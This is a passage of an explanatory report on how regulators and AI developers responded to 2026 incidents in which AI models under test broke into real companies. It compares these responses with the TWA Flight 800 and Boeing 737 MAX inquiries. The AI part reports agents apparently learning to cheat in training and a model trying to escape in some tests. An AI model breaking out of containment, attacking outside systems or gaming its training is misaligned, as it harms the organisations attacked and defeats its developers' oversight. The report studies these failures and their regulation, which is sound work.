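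Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reported that the White House had meanwhile completed a private process for reviewing models before release. Such a review could apply to several developers, but it would not necessarily have helped in July, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible.

President Trump opposed anything that would slow American companies. In late September he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although he had just agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers, according to Condon. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the US had announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. After another meeting in November, Trump said the two leaders agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but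 gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

The channel connects governments and places no duty on developers, so its value depends on what companies tell their own governments. OpenAI and Anthropic published their incidents, but neither the US nor the Chinese government can warn the other about an incident that a developer has kept to itself.

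The European Commission went further than the American officials. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission's AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

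According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies by December. These could open that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. None of the reports mentions similar questions to Google or Meta, although both had acknowledged break-ins before the October requests became public.

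### Reporting duties in California and the EU

California's law on leading AI models, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to notify the state of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. KQED concluded that the July intrusion did not qualify because it had not killed or injured anyone or caused a catastrophe. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, but not if this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

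The duty applies to every large developer, whether or not it has disclosed anything before. But the threshold for reporting is high, and reports go to the state rather than the public. The duty also begins only when a developer discovers an incident, so one that never searches its records may have nothing to report, even if they contain many incidents.

The EU's AI Act imposes broader duties on all developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU. They must assess and reduce serious risks, keep their models secure and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A serious incident generally has to involve harm such as a death, major disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, so it is unclear whether a break-in and the theft of some private code would count.

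The Act also exempts research, but lawyers dispute whether the exemption covers the tests in question (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). According to Stanciuc, the Commission might instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption seems more likely to cover OpenAI's research model, which was never for sale, than GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use when it took part in the attack.

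The planned investigations concern two companies, but their outcome could affect other developers. If the Commission establishes that the Act covers internal tests, every developer with a model on the European market will have reason to secure its tests. If the exemption holds, the Commission will have little power over a dangerous test, whoever runs it, until the model reaches the market. Grok's image scandal led to a new ban for all providers within months, partly because a bill was already before Parliament. As far as is publicly known, the 2026 break-ins had not led to a similar law by early December.

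### Proposals to slow down together

In July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to find a way to slow AI development if progress became too rapid. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Axios wrote that all the frontier companies had joined in signing it, which sounds like a firmer commitment than the endorsement the Inquirer reported. Anthropic said only that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed.

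The letter concerns the speed of development, and a slower pace would give developers more time to repair faulty training tasks and test their safeguards but would not oblige them to do either. Anthropic says it wants a lawful, verifiable and effective way to coordinate as soon as possible. According to Siddiqui, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff at a September meeting about a possible pause that OpenAI and its rivals would take together. Such an agreement would ease the competitive pressure on a company that pauses alone, if its competitors could check whether everyone was complying.

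In another joint letter, in August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned hospitals, water plants and similar organisations that they had only months to prepare for attacks by people using AI (beSpacific, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Better defences would also make it harder for a runaway model to break in, but the companies mostly asked potential victims to change and did not address their own training methods.

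OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

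Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the next three tokens in a text. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. A model that predicted the same tokens better might have a perplexity of 3. A limit on capability would therefore be a perplexity that developers agree not to go below for now.

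Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected a limit based on perplexity to push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

That last objection is especially important here because reinforcement learning can make a model far better at programming or hacking without lowering perplexity, which pretraining lowers directly. A developer that had reached the limit could stop pretraining and continue with reinforcement learning, the stage that probably taught OpenAI's agents to cheat. The agreement would then slow pretraining but encourage the stage that most needs attention. OpenAI's requirement to show safeguards might cover this case, but only if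 developers had to show them when they added reinforcement learning, not just when perplexity fell.

| Response | Whom it applies to | What it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses and new safeguards | OpenAI | Containment and speed, with some changes to training |
| Anthropic's pause of risky environments | Anthropic | Training and its monitoring |
| Anthropic's rules for testers | Anthropic and its partners | Containment and the design of tests |
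| Letter from state attorneys general | OpenAI | Possible past offences |
| Senator Blunt Rochester's letter | OpenAI and Anthropic | Security |
| Commission's questions and planned investigations | OpenAI and Anthropic | Security, outside evaluation and monitoring |
| California's reporting duty | All of the largest developers | Severe incidents |
| AI Act duties | All developers of the most capable models offered in the EU | Risk assessment, security and serious incidents |
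| US and China channel | The two governments | Exchange of information |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | No one yet | Speed |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Developers that agree to them | Speed, with safeguards as a condition |

The responses that directly affect training come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Laws that cover every developer impose a general duty to reduce risk, which might influence training, but none of them limits how many broken or exploitable tasks a developer may leave in its training environments.

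### Whether scrutiny discourages disclosure

These events could discourage developers from searching their records. OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of their failures, and the Commission responded with questions and plans for an investigation. Google kept its incidents private until a newspaper found out, and has faced no publicly reported investigation over them. Companies that say nothing also avoid having their incidents counted. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5% of certain tests. Mills explained that Anthropic had made all of those tests impossible to solve without escaping. A reader who missed that condition might think Opus 5.5 more dangerous than a rival's model with no published figure.

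OpenAI's announcement led to other disclosures. Anthropic says it began its search in response. It found incidents in Irregular's exercises, and Meta and Google later confirmed incidents in those exercises too. Without OpenAI's announcement, outsiders might have heard about these incidents much later or not at all.

The developers had different reasons to come forward. Hugging Face had already made the attack public when OpenAI admitted its part, and Google was responding to journalists. Anthropic is the best example of a company that looked for incidents and disclosed them without being forced to, since the victims it had contacted by then had not noticed the break-ins. It told the public before American officials sent their letters, and a few days before the Commission could begin fining such companies.

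Anthropic's later conduct is better evidence about the effect of scrutiny. The company disclosed a fourth incident in September, when the Commission could already fine it, and gave METR access for an independent review. OpenAI also continued to notify organisations its models might have affected. Scrutiny evidently did not silence either company, but both were already under suspicion and would have looked much worse if somebody else had exposed a further incident. A developer that nobody suspects has more to lose by speaking first, and outsiders cannot tell how many such developers have decided not to look for incidents.

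Regulators could reduce this disadvantage without being more lenient with OpenAI or Anthropic. The Commission could ask every developer covered by the AI Act how many test runs it has searched, how it searched them and what it found. Legislators could also require testing companies to report break-ins directly to a regulator. Irregular knew by late July which developers' models had attacked real companies, so under such a rule a regulator would have heard about Google's incidents weeks before the newspapers did.

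## TWA Flight 800: a crash traced to a design rule all manufacturers followed

After TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off New York in 1996, investigators traced the accident to a design rule that all manufacturers of large passenger jets followed. US regulators then required every manufacturer, not just Boeing, to check its fuel tanks for similar faults. This is the clearest aviation example of an accident traced to methods shared across an industry. But the regulators took twelve years to order a change to the tanks of aircraft already in service.

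### The explosion and the suspicion of a bomb

On the evening of 17 July 1996, TWA Flight 800 broke apart about twelve minutes after leaving New York for Paris, killing all 230 people on board. Many people suspected a bomb or a missile, partly because the break-up was sudden, the flight was international, and the United States was hosting the Olympics that summer. Of 736 witnesses, 258 described something like a streak of light. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) found traces of explosives on three pieces of wreckage.

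The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent four years on the case. Its report, *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean* (2000), explains why it rejected the bomb and missile theories. Salvage teams recovered about 95% of the fuselage, and none of it had the pitting or cratering that a bomb or warhead leaves. No missing area was large enough to have contained all the damage that either would have caused. Tests showed that explosive residue disappears after two days in seawater. The pieces with traces of explosive had very probably been there longer, so the traces may well have come from the military ships and personnel that recovered them. The streak of light was probably the aircraft, which flew on in flames after its nose broke off.

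The explosion had started in the centre wing tank, which lies under the cabin between the wings. The tank was almost empty of liquid fuel but full of vapour. Air-conditioning machinery directly beneath it had been running at the gate for about two and a half hours and had warmed it. The NTSB estimated from test flights that the vapour was between 38 and 53°C. Laboratory tests indicated that such vapour would burn at that altitude from about 36°C. The burning could raise the pressure by 39 to 52 pounds per square inch, about twice what one of the tank's internal beams could withstand.

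The NTSB could not determine for certain what ignited the vapour. It thought the most likely source was a short circuit outside the tank that sent too much voltage through the fuel gauge wiring. The captain had remarked on a "crazy" fuel-flow indicator shortly before the explosion, and the recovered gauge showed 640 pounds of fuel, though the refueller had recorded 300. But salvage teams found only about four feet of the gauge wiring from inside the tank, and fire would probably have hidden any mark left by a spark.

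### Why the NTSB rejected the design rule

A fuel tank explodes only if it contains both a flammable mixture of vapour and air and an ignition source. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review, Flammability Reduction* (2001), regulators and the industry had always assumed that the vapour could burn at any time, and had concentrated on keeping ignition sources out. This was cautious in one respect, because a manufacturer could not excuse a possible spark by arguing that the vapour was usually too cool to burn, but it made safety depend entirely on foreseeing every spark.

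The NTSB called this approach "fundamentally flawed" because experience had shown that nobody could predict and reliably eliminate every ignition source. Much of its argument concerned fault trees, which are diagrams engineers use to trace a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could cause it and to calculate how probable each combination is.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a calculation can go wrong. Suppose an explosion requires both a damaged wire inside the tank and a short circuit outside it. If the chance of a damaged wire is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a short circuit is 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, the chance of both is 1 in a billion per hour, which regulators consider extremely improbable. But mechanics rarely see inside a tank, so a damaged wire can go unnoticed for years. If one in ten old aircraft has one, the average chance across the fleet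 is 1 in a million per hour, a thousand times higher.

Boeing prepared a fault tree for the investigation, and NASA specialists concluded that many of its failure rates and exposure times were unrealistically low. Boeing replied that the analysis had not gone through the review that normally precedes approval of an aircraft. That is a fair defence of the company, but the method is still limited because even a careful analyst cannot assign a probability to a failure that nobody has thought of.

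The NTSB also objected that the rule conflicted with a basic principle of aircraft design, that no single failure should bring an aircraft down. When the vapour in a fuel tank is flammable, a single spark can cause an explosion that destroys the aircraft.

Earlier explosions supported the NTSB. The FAA had listed at least 26 fuel tank fires and explosions in military and civilian transport aircraft since 1959, including Flight 800. The NTSB discussed three that it had helped to investigate:

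- **Madrid, 1976.** Lightning struck an Iranian Air Force 747, a wing tank exploded and all 17 people on board died.
- **Bogotá, 1989.** A small bomb went off in an Avianca 727. The blast did not itself break up the aircraft, but it punctured the centre tank and ignited the vapour, and all 107 people on board died.
- **Manila, 1990.** The centre tank of a Philippine Airlines 737 exploded as the aircraft was leaving the gate, killing eight people. Investigators suspected a faulty switch and damaged wires but never confirmed the source.

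The ignition sources differed, but flammable vapour was present every time. Madrid is the weakest of the three as evidence about modern aircraft, because the tanks held some of an older, more flammable fuel that airlines no longer use. Bogotá is stronger evidence than it first appears, because although no manufacturer can prevent a bombing through design, the aircraft might have survived this one if the vapour had been unable to burn.

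### How far the fault was Boeing's or TWA's

Investigators found cracked insulation, metal shavings and substandard repairs in the wiring of the TWA aircraft. They also inspected other operators' aircraft and found the same kinds of damage. The NTSB concluded that TWA's maintenance was in line with industry practice and that the industry had paid too little attention to wiring. In Kelley's terms, the investigators had collected the consensus information that people usually lack.

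Boeing's responsibility went beyond following the shared rule. The NTSB named the heat source under the 747's centre tank as a contributing factor, along with the ignition rule. Some other Boeing and Airbus models had the same arrangement, but the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 and the Lockheed L-1011 had their air-conditioning machinery in the nose. By the FAA's estimate at the time, tanks next to a heat source contained flammable vapour for about 30% of operating time, compared with 5% in aircraft without that arrangement. All manufacturers followed the rule, but only some had designs that made relying on it so risky. Boeing had studied overheating in this tank in 1980, for a military version of the 747, although that study was about fuel pumps rather than explosions. Boeing's staff on the investigation learned of the study only late in the inquiry.

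Not finding the ignition source may have helped people see the wider problem. After Manila, where investigators had a suspect switch, the NTSB recommended inspecting switches and wiring and testing fuel pumps. If salvage teams had found one burnt wire from Flight 800, regulators might have settled for replacing that type of wire. Instead, in December 1996, years before it named a probable cause, the NTSB recommended that the FAA stop airliners from flying with explosive vapour in their tanks.

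The NTSB could criticise the FAA's own certification rule because it was independent of the manufacturers, the airlines and the FAA, and because Congress had told it to evaluate other government agencies as well as find probable causes. By law, its accident reports also cannot be used in civil suits for damages. METR, by comparison, has investigated AI developers only on terms it agreed with them. The NTSB still relied on Boeing for much of its technical information, as the late discovery of the 1980 study shows.

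The investigators also had physical evidence that did not depend on anyone's account. They used where each piece landed and how it had broken to work out the order in which the aircraft broke up. Finally, all manufacturers had to satisfy the same US certification code. A weakness in the code therefore affected every manufacturer's approval process, and the FAA could correct it for all of them at once.

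### The 2001 regulation: every manufacturer searches

The FAA at first disagreed with the NTSB about the vapour and kept looking for ignition sources, on many aircraft models besides the 747. Airline and manufacturers' associations organised inspections of the fuel tanks of more than 800 aircraft. Separately, the FAA received reports of electrical arcs inside fuel pumps on the Lockheed L-1011 and of corroded electrical connections in an Airbus A300. On one Boeing 737, an arc had burned through a metal conduit into the tank. By 2001 the FAA had required or proposed design changes to aircraft from eight manufacturers, counting McDonnell Douglas separately from Boeing, which had bought it.

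The FAA reasoned that many manufacturers' designs were similar, so a fault on one model could develop on others. Its May 2001 regulation gave manufacturers, and companies that had modified fuel systems, 18 months to review those systems and show that no foreseeable failure would cause an explosion. The FAA had previously relied on voluntary reviews, which some manufacturers had completed promptly while others had not put in the resources. Because the regulation applied to all of them, manufacturers could no longer gain an advantage by delaying.

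The regulation also required manufacturers to limit flammable vapour, but only in new designs. For the existing fleet, the FAA enforced the old rule more thoroughly instead of replacing it. That effort was delayed when the FAA's *Fuel Tank Safety Compliance Extension (Final Rule) and Aging Airplane Program Update* (2004) moved the airlines' deadline for new maintenance programmes from December 2004 to December 2008.

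### The 2008 regulation: making the vapour safer

The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) lists several dangers that manufacturers had missed in their reviews, including a screw that could fall into the electrical windings of an Airbus A320 fuel pump. Mechanics had left a vent cover off a Boeing 777, which then flew for over 30 days with an opening between its centre tank and the wheel well, where hot brakes could have ignited the vapour. In 2006 a wing tank exploded on a Boeing 727 in Bangalore after its operator had carried out a repair meant to prevent sparks. These cases are good evidence for the NTSB's argument because they occurred after manufacturers had looked hard for this kind of fault.

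By then, inerting systems had also become an affordable remedy. They lower the proportion of oxygen in the tank, usually by adding nitrogen, until the vapour can no longer burn. Years of research by the FAA and the industry had made them much cheaper than expected. The 2008 regulation limited how much of the time a tank could be flammable, typically to 3% for the riskiest tanks, but did not require inerting.

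| | 2001 regulation | 2008 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim for existing aircraft | Find and remove ignition sources | Reduce the time during which vapour can burn |
| Aircraft affected | About 7,000 on the US register | About 2,700 existing and 2,300 future Airbus and Boeing aircraft in US service |
| Main deadline | Design reviews within 18 months | No passenger flights after 2016 with an unmodified high-risk tank, or a year later for some airlines |

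The FAA acknowledged that the 2008 requirements were costly, but it estimated that losing one full large jet would cost $1.2 billion or more, and it expected the regulation to prevent one or two accidents over 35 years. It also warned that the public might mistake another explosion for terrorism and that the resulting alarm could disrupt air travel, a concern that recalls the first days after Flight 800.

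The Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, disputed the benefits, arguing that the 2001 reviews would prevent 90% of future explosions, not the 50% the FAA assumed. The FAA had forecast four explosions in 35 years without further measures. If the reviews prevented half of them, a system that was 95% effective would prevent 1.9 of the remaining two. If the reviews prevented 90%, the same system would prevent only about 0.4. (Both figures ignore the years needed to install it.) The FAA replied that the association had supplied no data for its 90%, that Sandia National Laboratories had found 50% reasonable, and that new ignition sources were still being found.

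The industry won part of its argument with the FAA over how often such explosions were likely. The FAA had estimated one explosion for every 60 million flight hours in aircraft with heated centre tanks. Most of the companies that objected argued for a rate of one in 140 million, since there had been three explosions in about 430 million hours. Boeing proposed one in 100 million, to allow for the safety improvements made since Flight 800, and the FAA accepted that.

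Airbus and several airlines argued that the problem was specific to Boeing. They pointed out that the fuel tanks that had exploded were Boeing's and that Airbus's designs were at least a decade newer, and Airbus said it had learned from earlier designs. The aerospace company BAE Systems suggested issuing orders only for the Boeing 737 and 747. The FAA answered that Boeing and Airbus both put air-conditioning machinery under the centre tank, ran gauge wires alongside high-energy wiring and bought fuel pumps from the same suppliers. The 2001 reviews had also found similar numbers of ignition sources in both companies' aircraft.

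Airbus's clean record was weaker evidence than it looked, because its fleet had flown far fewer hours. Even if its aircraft with heated tanks had flown 100 million hours, they would have had a 37% chance of avoiding an explosion at the FAA's rate of one per 100 million hours. But the FAA conceded that it had no reliable data on how often ignition sources developed in different types of aircraft, so it could not rule out that Boeing's were somewhat more dangerous. The comparison of designs justified including Airbus in the regulation, but it did not prove that Airbus's and Boeing's aircraft were equally risky.

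Boeing was planning to install inerting systems on all its new aircraft whatever the FAA decided, so it had a commercial reason to accept a rule that would make its main rival do the same.

### What twelve years of delay left undone

Airbus and several airlines also asked for more research before any regulation. The FAA refused, but it had already needed seven years of research to develop a practical inerting system, and it took almost three more years to turn its November 2005 proposal into a final rule. In 2001, more than four years after the NTSB had asked for tanks without explosive vapour, the centre tank of a Thai Airways 737 exploded on the ground in Bangkok, killing one person. The NTSB kept the issue on its list of most wanted safety improvements from 2002, according to AviationPros' *NTSB Chairman Commends FAA on Major Advancement In Aviation Safety*, but it could only recommend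 a change. The decision belonged to the FAA, which had to weigh the cost and answer the industry's objections.

The final rule also covered less than the NTSB had wanted. Ordinary wing tanks needed no new equipment, because the FAA knew of no fatal explosion in one that held modern fuel. The rule also exempted existing cargo aircraft, over the objections of pilots' unions, who thought a crew's safety should not depend on whether the aircraft carried passengers or cargo. Manufacturers did not have to develop a modification for aircraft built before 1992, and an airline that did not want to pay for one could keep such an aircraft flying by converting it to carry cargo.

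## The Boeing 737 MAX: blame moved from an airline to a manufacturer to its regulator

The 737 MAX case is narrower than the fuel tank case. All manufacturers had followed the rule about ignition sources, but only Boeing designed the software that brought down two MAX aircraft within five months, killing 346 people. Boeing did share with its competitors the procedure regulators use to approve a design. Blame fell first on an airline, then on Boeing, and finally on the FAA and that procedure.

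### Why suspicion fell on Lion Air

On 29 October 2018 a nearly new MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's notice *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

Lion Air was an easy company to suspect. Its earlier accidents had killed 25 people, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016 (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). The day before the crash, a mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor to the aircraft. He later supplied photographs of the work, but investigators rejected them because they showed a different aircraft.

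On the next flight the new sensor gave false readings and the nose kept dropping. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, worked out what to do, and the crew used switches to cut electric power to part of the tail and landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches, so the crew of Flight 610 took over the aircraft without knowing how the previous crew had handled the problem.

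A month after the crash, Indonesian investigators named equipment failures and the airline's inadequate safety measures as contributing factors, according to DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy*. They also reported that an automatic system had kept pushing the plane's nose down, but thought it was too early to tell whether this had contributed to the crash.

### How one sensor could push the nose down

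The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in a slightly different position, which can make the nose rise too readily in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counteract this. An aircraft stalls, or loses lift, if its wings meet the oncoming air at too steep an angle. Two sensors on the fuselage measure this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. On Flight 610 the sequence was as follows:

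1. The left sensor gave a reading about 21 degrees too high.
2. MCAS did not compare it with the right sensor, so it responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall.
3. It tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down for up to 10 seconds.
4. The pilots stopped and reversed the movement with switches on their control columns.
5. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again, because the reading was still wrong.

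MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft went into its final dive. The pilots could have stopped this by cutting power to the stabiliser, but nobody had told them that MCAS existed. They were also dealing with a shaking control column and several misleading warnings.

Boeing had kept MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In March 2016 its managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the manual, and the FAA officials who approved the request did not know about the redesign. Some Boeing employees had seen the danger. One asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. When another raised the problem of faulty readings in 2016, a colleague assured him that MCAS would shut down immediately.

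### What Boeing and the FAA told pilots

On 6 November 2018 Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that directed crews to "existing procedures" for a stabiliser that moves by itself. The next day the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave the same instruction and warned of a possible "impact with terrain", according to a hearing memo from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). Neither document mentioned MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from its draft because it thought an unfamiliar term might confuse a crew in an emergency.

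The FAA had a point, since a crew in trouble needs instructions more than a diagnosis. But Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that an MCAS fault produced different symptoms from an ordinary runaway stabiliser, so pilots who expected the ordinary kind would take longer to recognise it. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after they had pressed for details.

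Later that month, Boeing officials met with the American Airlines pilots' union. One official called MCAS "just a little bit of software in the flight control system". The officials denied that a single failure could cause a crash, arguing that the trained pilot was part of the system. On that view, almost any crash that began with a faulty sensor would also be a failure by the crew.

The officials did not mention that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test, and could not establish whether the officials at the meeting knew of it.

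### The estimate of fifteen crashes

In December 2018 FAA staff estimated that, even with the emergency directive in force, the MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes over about 30 years if Boeing never fixed MCAS. That would be about one crash every two years, with over 2,900 deaths in total. They based the estimate on a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft and assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. The FAA let the MAX keep flying and expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019.

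The decision looks less reckless when the risk is measured over seven months rather than 30 years. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for the full 30 years, 15 crashes would be one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for seven months would total about 233 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash before the correction would be about 2.4%. The true figure would be higher if the fleet took years to reach its full size. The result also depends on the assumption about pilots. If one crew in four failed to respond properly, the crash rate would be 25 times higher and the chance of at least one crash would be about 46%.

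The FAA had strong reason to suspect that its estimate of one crew in 100 failing was too optimistic. Of the two crews known to have faced the fault, one had crashed and the other had needed a third pilot's help. At the estimated rate, the chance that at least one of two crews would fail is about 2%. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, however, and other crews might have dealt with the fault without anyone hearing of it. Neither Lion Air crew had the November directive, either.

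It is unclear how many senior officials knew about the estimate. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told committee staff that he was not familiar with its details. In February 2019, when he briefed two leading members of the committee, the FAA was still describing the Lion Air crash as a "one-off".

### The Ethiopian Airlines crash and the grounding

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. One sensor had again given false readings, and MCAS had activated four times. Experienced American pilots had praised this airline's training, and the aircraft had no known technical problems. In Kelley's terms, there was now consensus across airlines, and the aircraft was the common factor.

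The crew at first followed part of the recommended procedure by cutting power to the stabiliser. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand, and when they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. They had also left the engines at take-off power. US and French investigators later complained that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Still, the procedure was much harder to carry out than the November advice had suggested.

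China grounded the MAX the day after the crash, and Australia, Britain, France, Germany and others followed by 12 March. That evening the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said a review had found "no systemic performance issues". The next morning Boeing showed the FAA the overlaid flight paths of the two aircraft and reported that wreckage indicated the Ethiopian aircraft's flaps were up, as they must be for MCAS to operate. Bahrami recommended a grounding to Elwell, and the FAA ordered it that afternoon.

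The FAA prided itself on relying on data, but it applied that standard unevenly. It wanted proof of a common cause before grounding the aircraft, even though it had kept the aircraft flying based on a poorly supported assumption about pilots. Foreign regulators considered a second crash of a new model enough reason to ground it.

### What the emphasis on pilots delayed

The crashes were 132 days apart. When the FAA issued its directive in November, after the first crash, it had already decided that Boeing would have to change MCAS, so it does not seem to have blamed the Lion Air crew alone. Boeing began work on new software soon after that crash.

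Confidence in pilots made it seem safe to wait. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes. In January 2019 it proposed that pilots moving from the previous 737 to the MAX get the lowest available level of training on MCAS, which only required them to read about it.

Those who first blamed Lion Air were partly right. The airline had maintained the aircraft badly, and a crew that cut power to the stabilizer trim motor early could have saved it. But those facts didn't mean that pilots at other airlines would cope with the same fault. Better maintenance would have made a bad sensor less likely, but the aircraft would still have been unsafe when one failed.

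### What the inquiries concluded

Indonesia's investigators published their final report in October 2019. They identified nine factors that combined to cause the crash, and said it might not have happened if any one of them had been absent (Karmini and Mason, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*). They criticised Lion Air for not grounding the aircraft after the earlier faults, and found 31 pages missing from its maintenance logs (South China Morning Post, *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*). They also criticised MCAS for relying on one sensor. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, told the Los Angeles Times that the report confirmed both Boeing's failure and the FAA's lack of oversight (*Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019). According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy,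 2019), the investigators found that Boeing started a chain of events that led to a crash only because of other failures.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examined how the aircraft was approved rather than how the airline operated it. Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities wrote it at the FAA's request. Much of it concerned delegation, under which the FAA authorises a manufacturer's own employees to check on its behalf that a design meets the regulations. The panel noted that most aviation authorities delegate, and thought that even extensive delegation was safe with adequate supervision. But it found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The office that supervised Boeing had too few experienced engineers, and there were signs that Boeing had put undue pressure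 on its delegated staff.

The panel criticised a second common procedure. When a manufacturer changes an existing aircraft, regulators assess the changed parts and whatever those changes affect, and may accept older standards elsewhere. The MAX therefore had to meet a mixture of requirements, some dating from 1967. The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure, but that it did not adequately address how multiple changes interact.

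The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was much harsher. Its report blames Boeing for faulty assumptions and concealment, and accuses the FAA of "regulatory capture", meaning it served the industry it was supposed to supervise. In a 2016 survey, 39% of responding Boeing employees delegated to act for the FAA had perceived undue pressure. The committee documented four cases in which these employees failed to represent the FAA's interests, mostly by keeping important information from it, though not every case involved a broken rule. Democratic staff wrote the report, which may explain some of its language, but they drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews.

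After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA both concluded that Boeing had complied with the regulations. The committee faulted the regulations themselves, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. According to HSToday's summary of the audit, Boeing's arrangements also did not ensure that its staff who did delegated work for the FAA were adequately independent.

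These findings justify changing the common procedure, but they are not a reason to suspect every aircraft approved under it. US airlines had lost one passenger in an accident in more than ten years while the FAA was delegating much of its work. Boeing also had its own reasons to play down MCAS, because it was competing with Airbus's A320neo and wanted to sell an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training. The procedure let a manufacturer get a weak design approved, but Boeing's own decisions produced that design.

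American prosecutors placed blame even more narrowly. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, based on the conduct of two Boeing technical pilots. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots, the only person to stand trial over the MAX.

### Who had to change

Boeing had to redesign MCAS. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022), the regulator identified seven safety issues and tested new software that used two flight control computers at once. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot overpower the pilots. The FAA also required simulator training and let the MAX fly again in November 2020.

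Congress changed the procedure for other manufacturers too. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the people it delegates work to, and forbids manufacturers from interfering with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including information about systems that can act without a command from the pilot. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. If that requirement had applied to the redesign of MCAS, the FAA would have had to examine the assumption that failed in both crashes.

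The law also encouraged the use of technical advisory boards, in which experts re-examine new designs. The FAA used one for the MAX and another for Boeing's larger 777X, according to Union College.

In one provision prompted by the MAX, Congress set a two-year deadline after which newly approved airliners would need a modern system for displaying faults and ranking warnings by importance. The 737 was the only Boeing airliner without such a system. In December 2022, when it was clear that two further versions of the MAX would miss the deadline, Congress exempted them but required other safety improvements.

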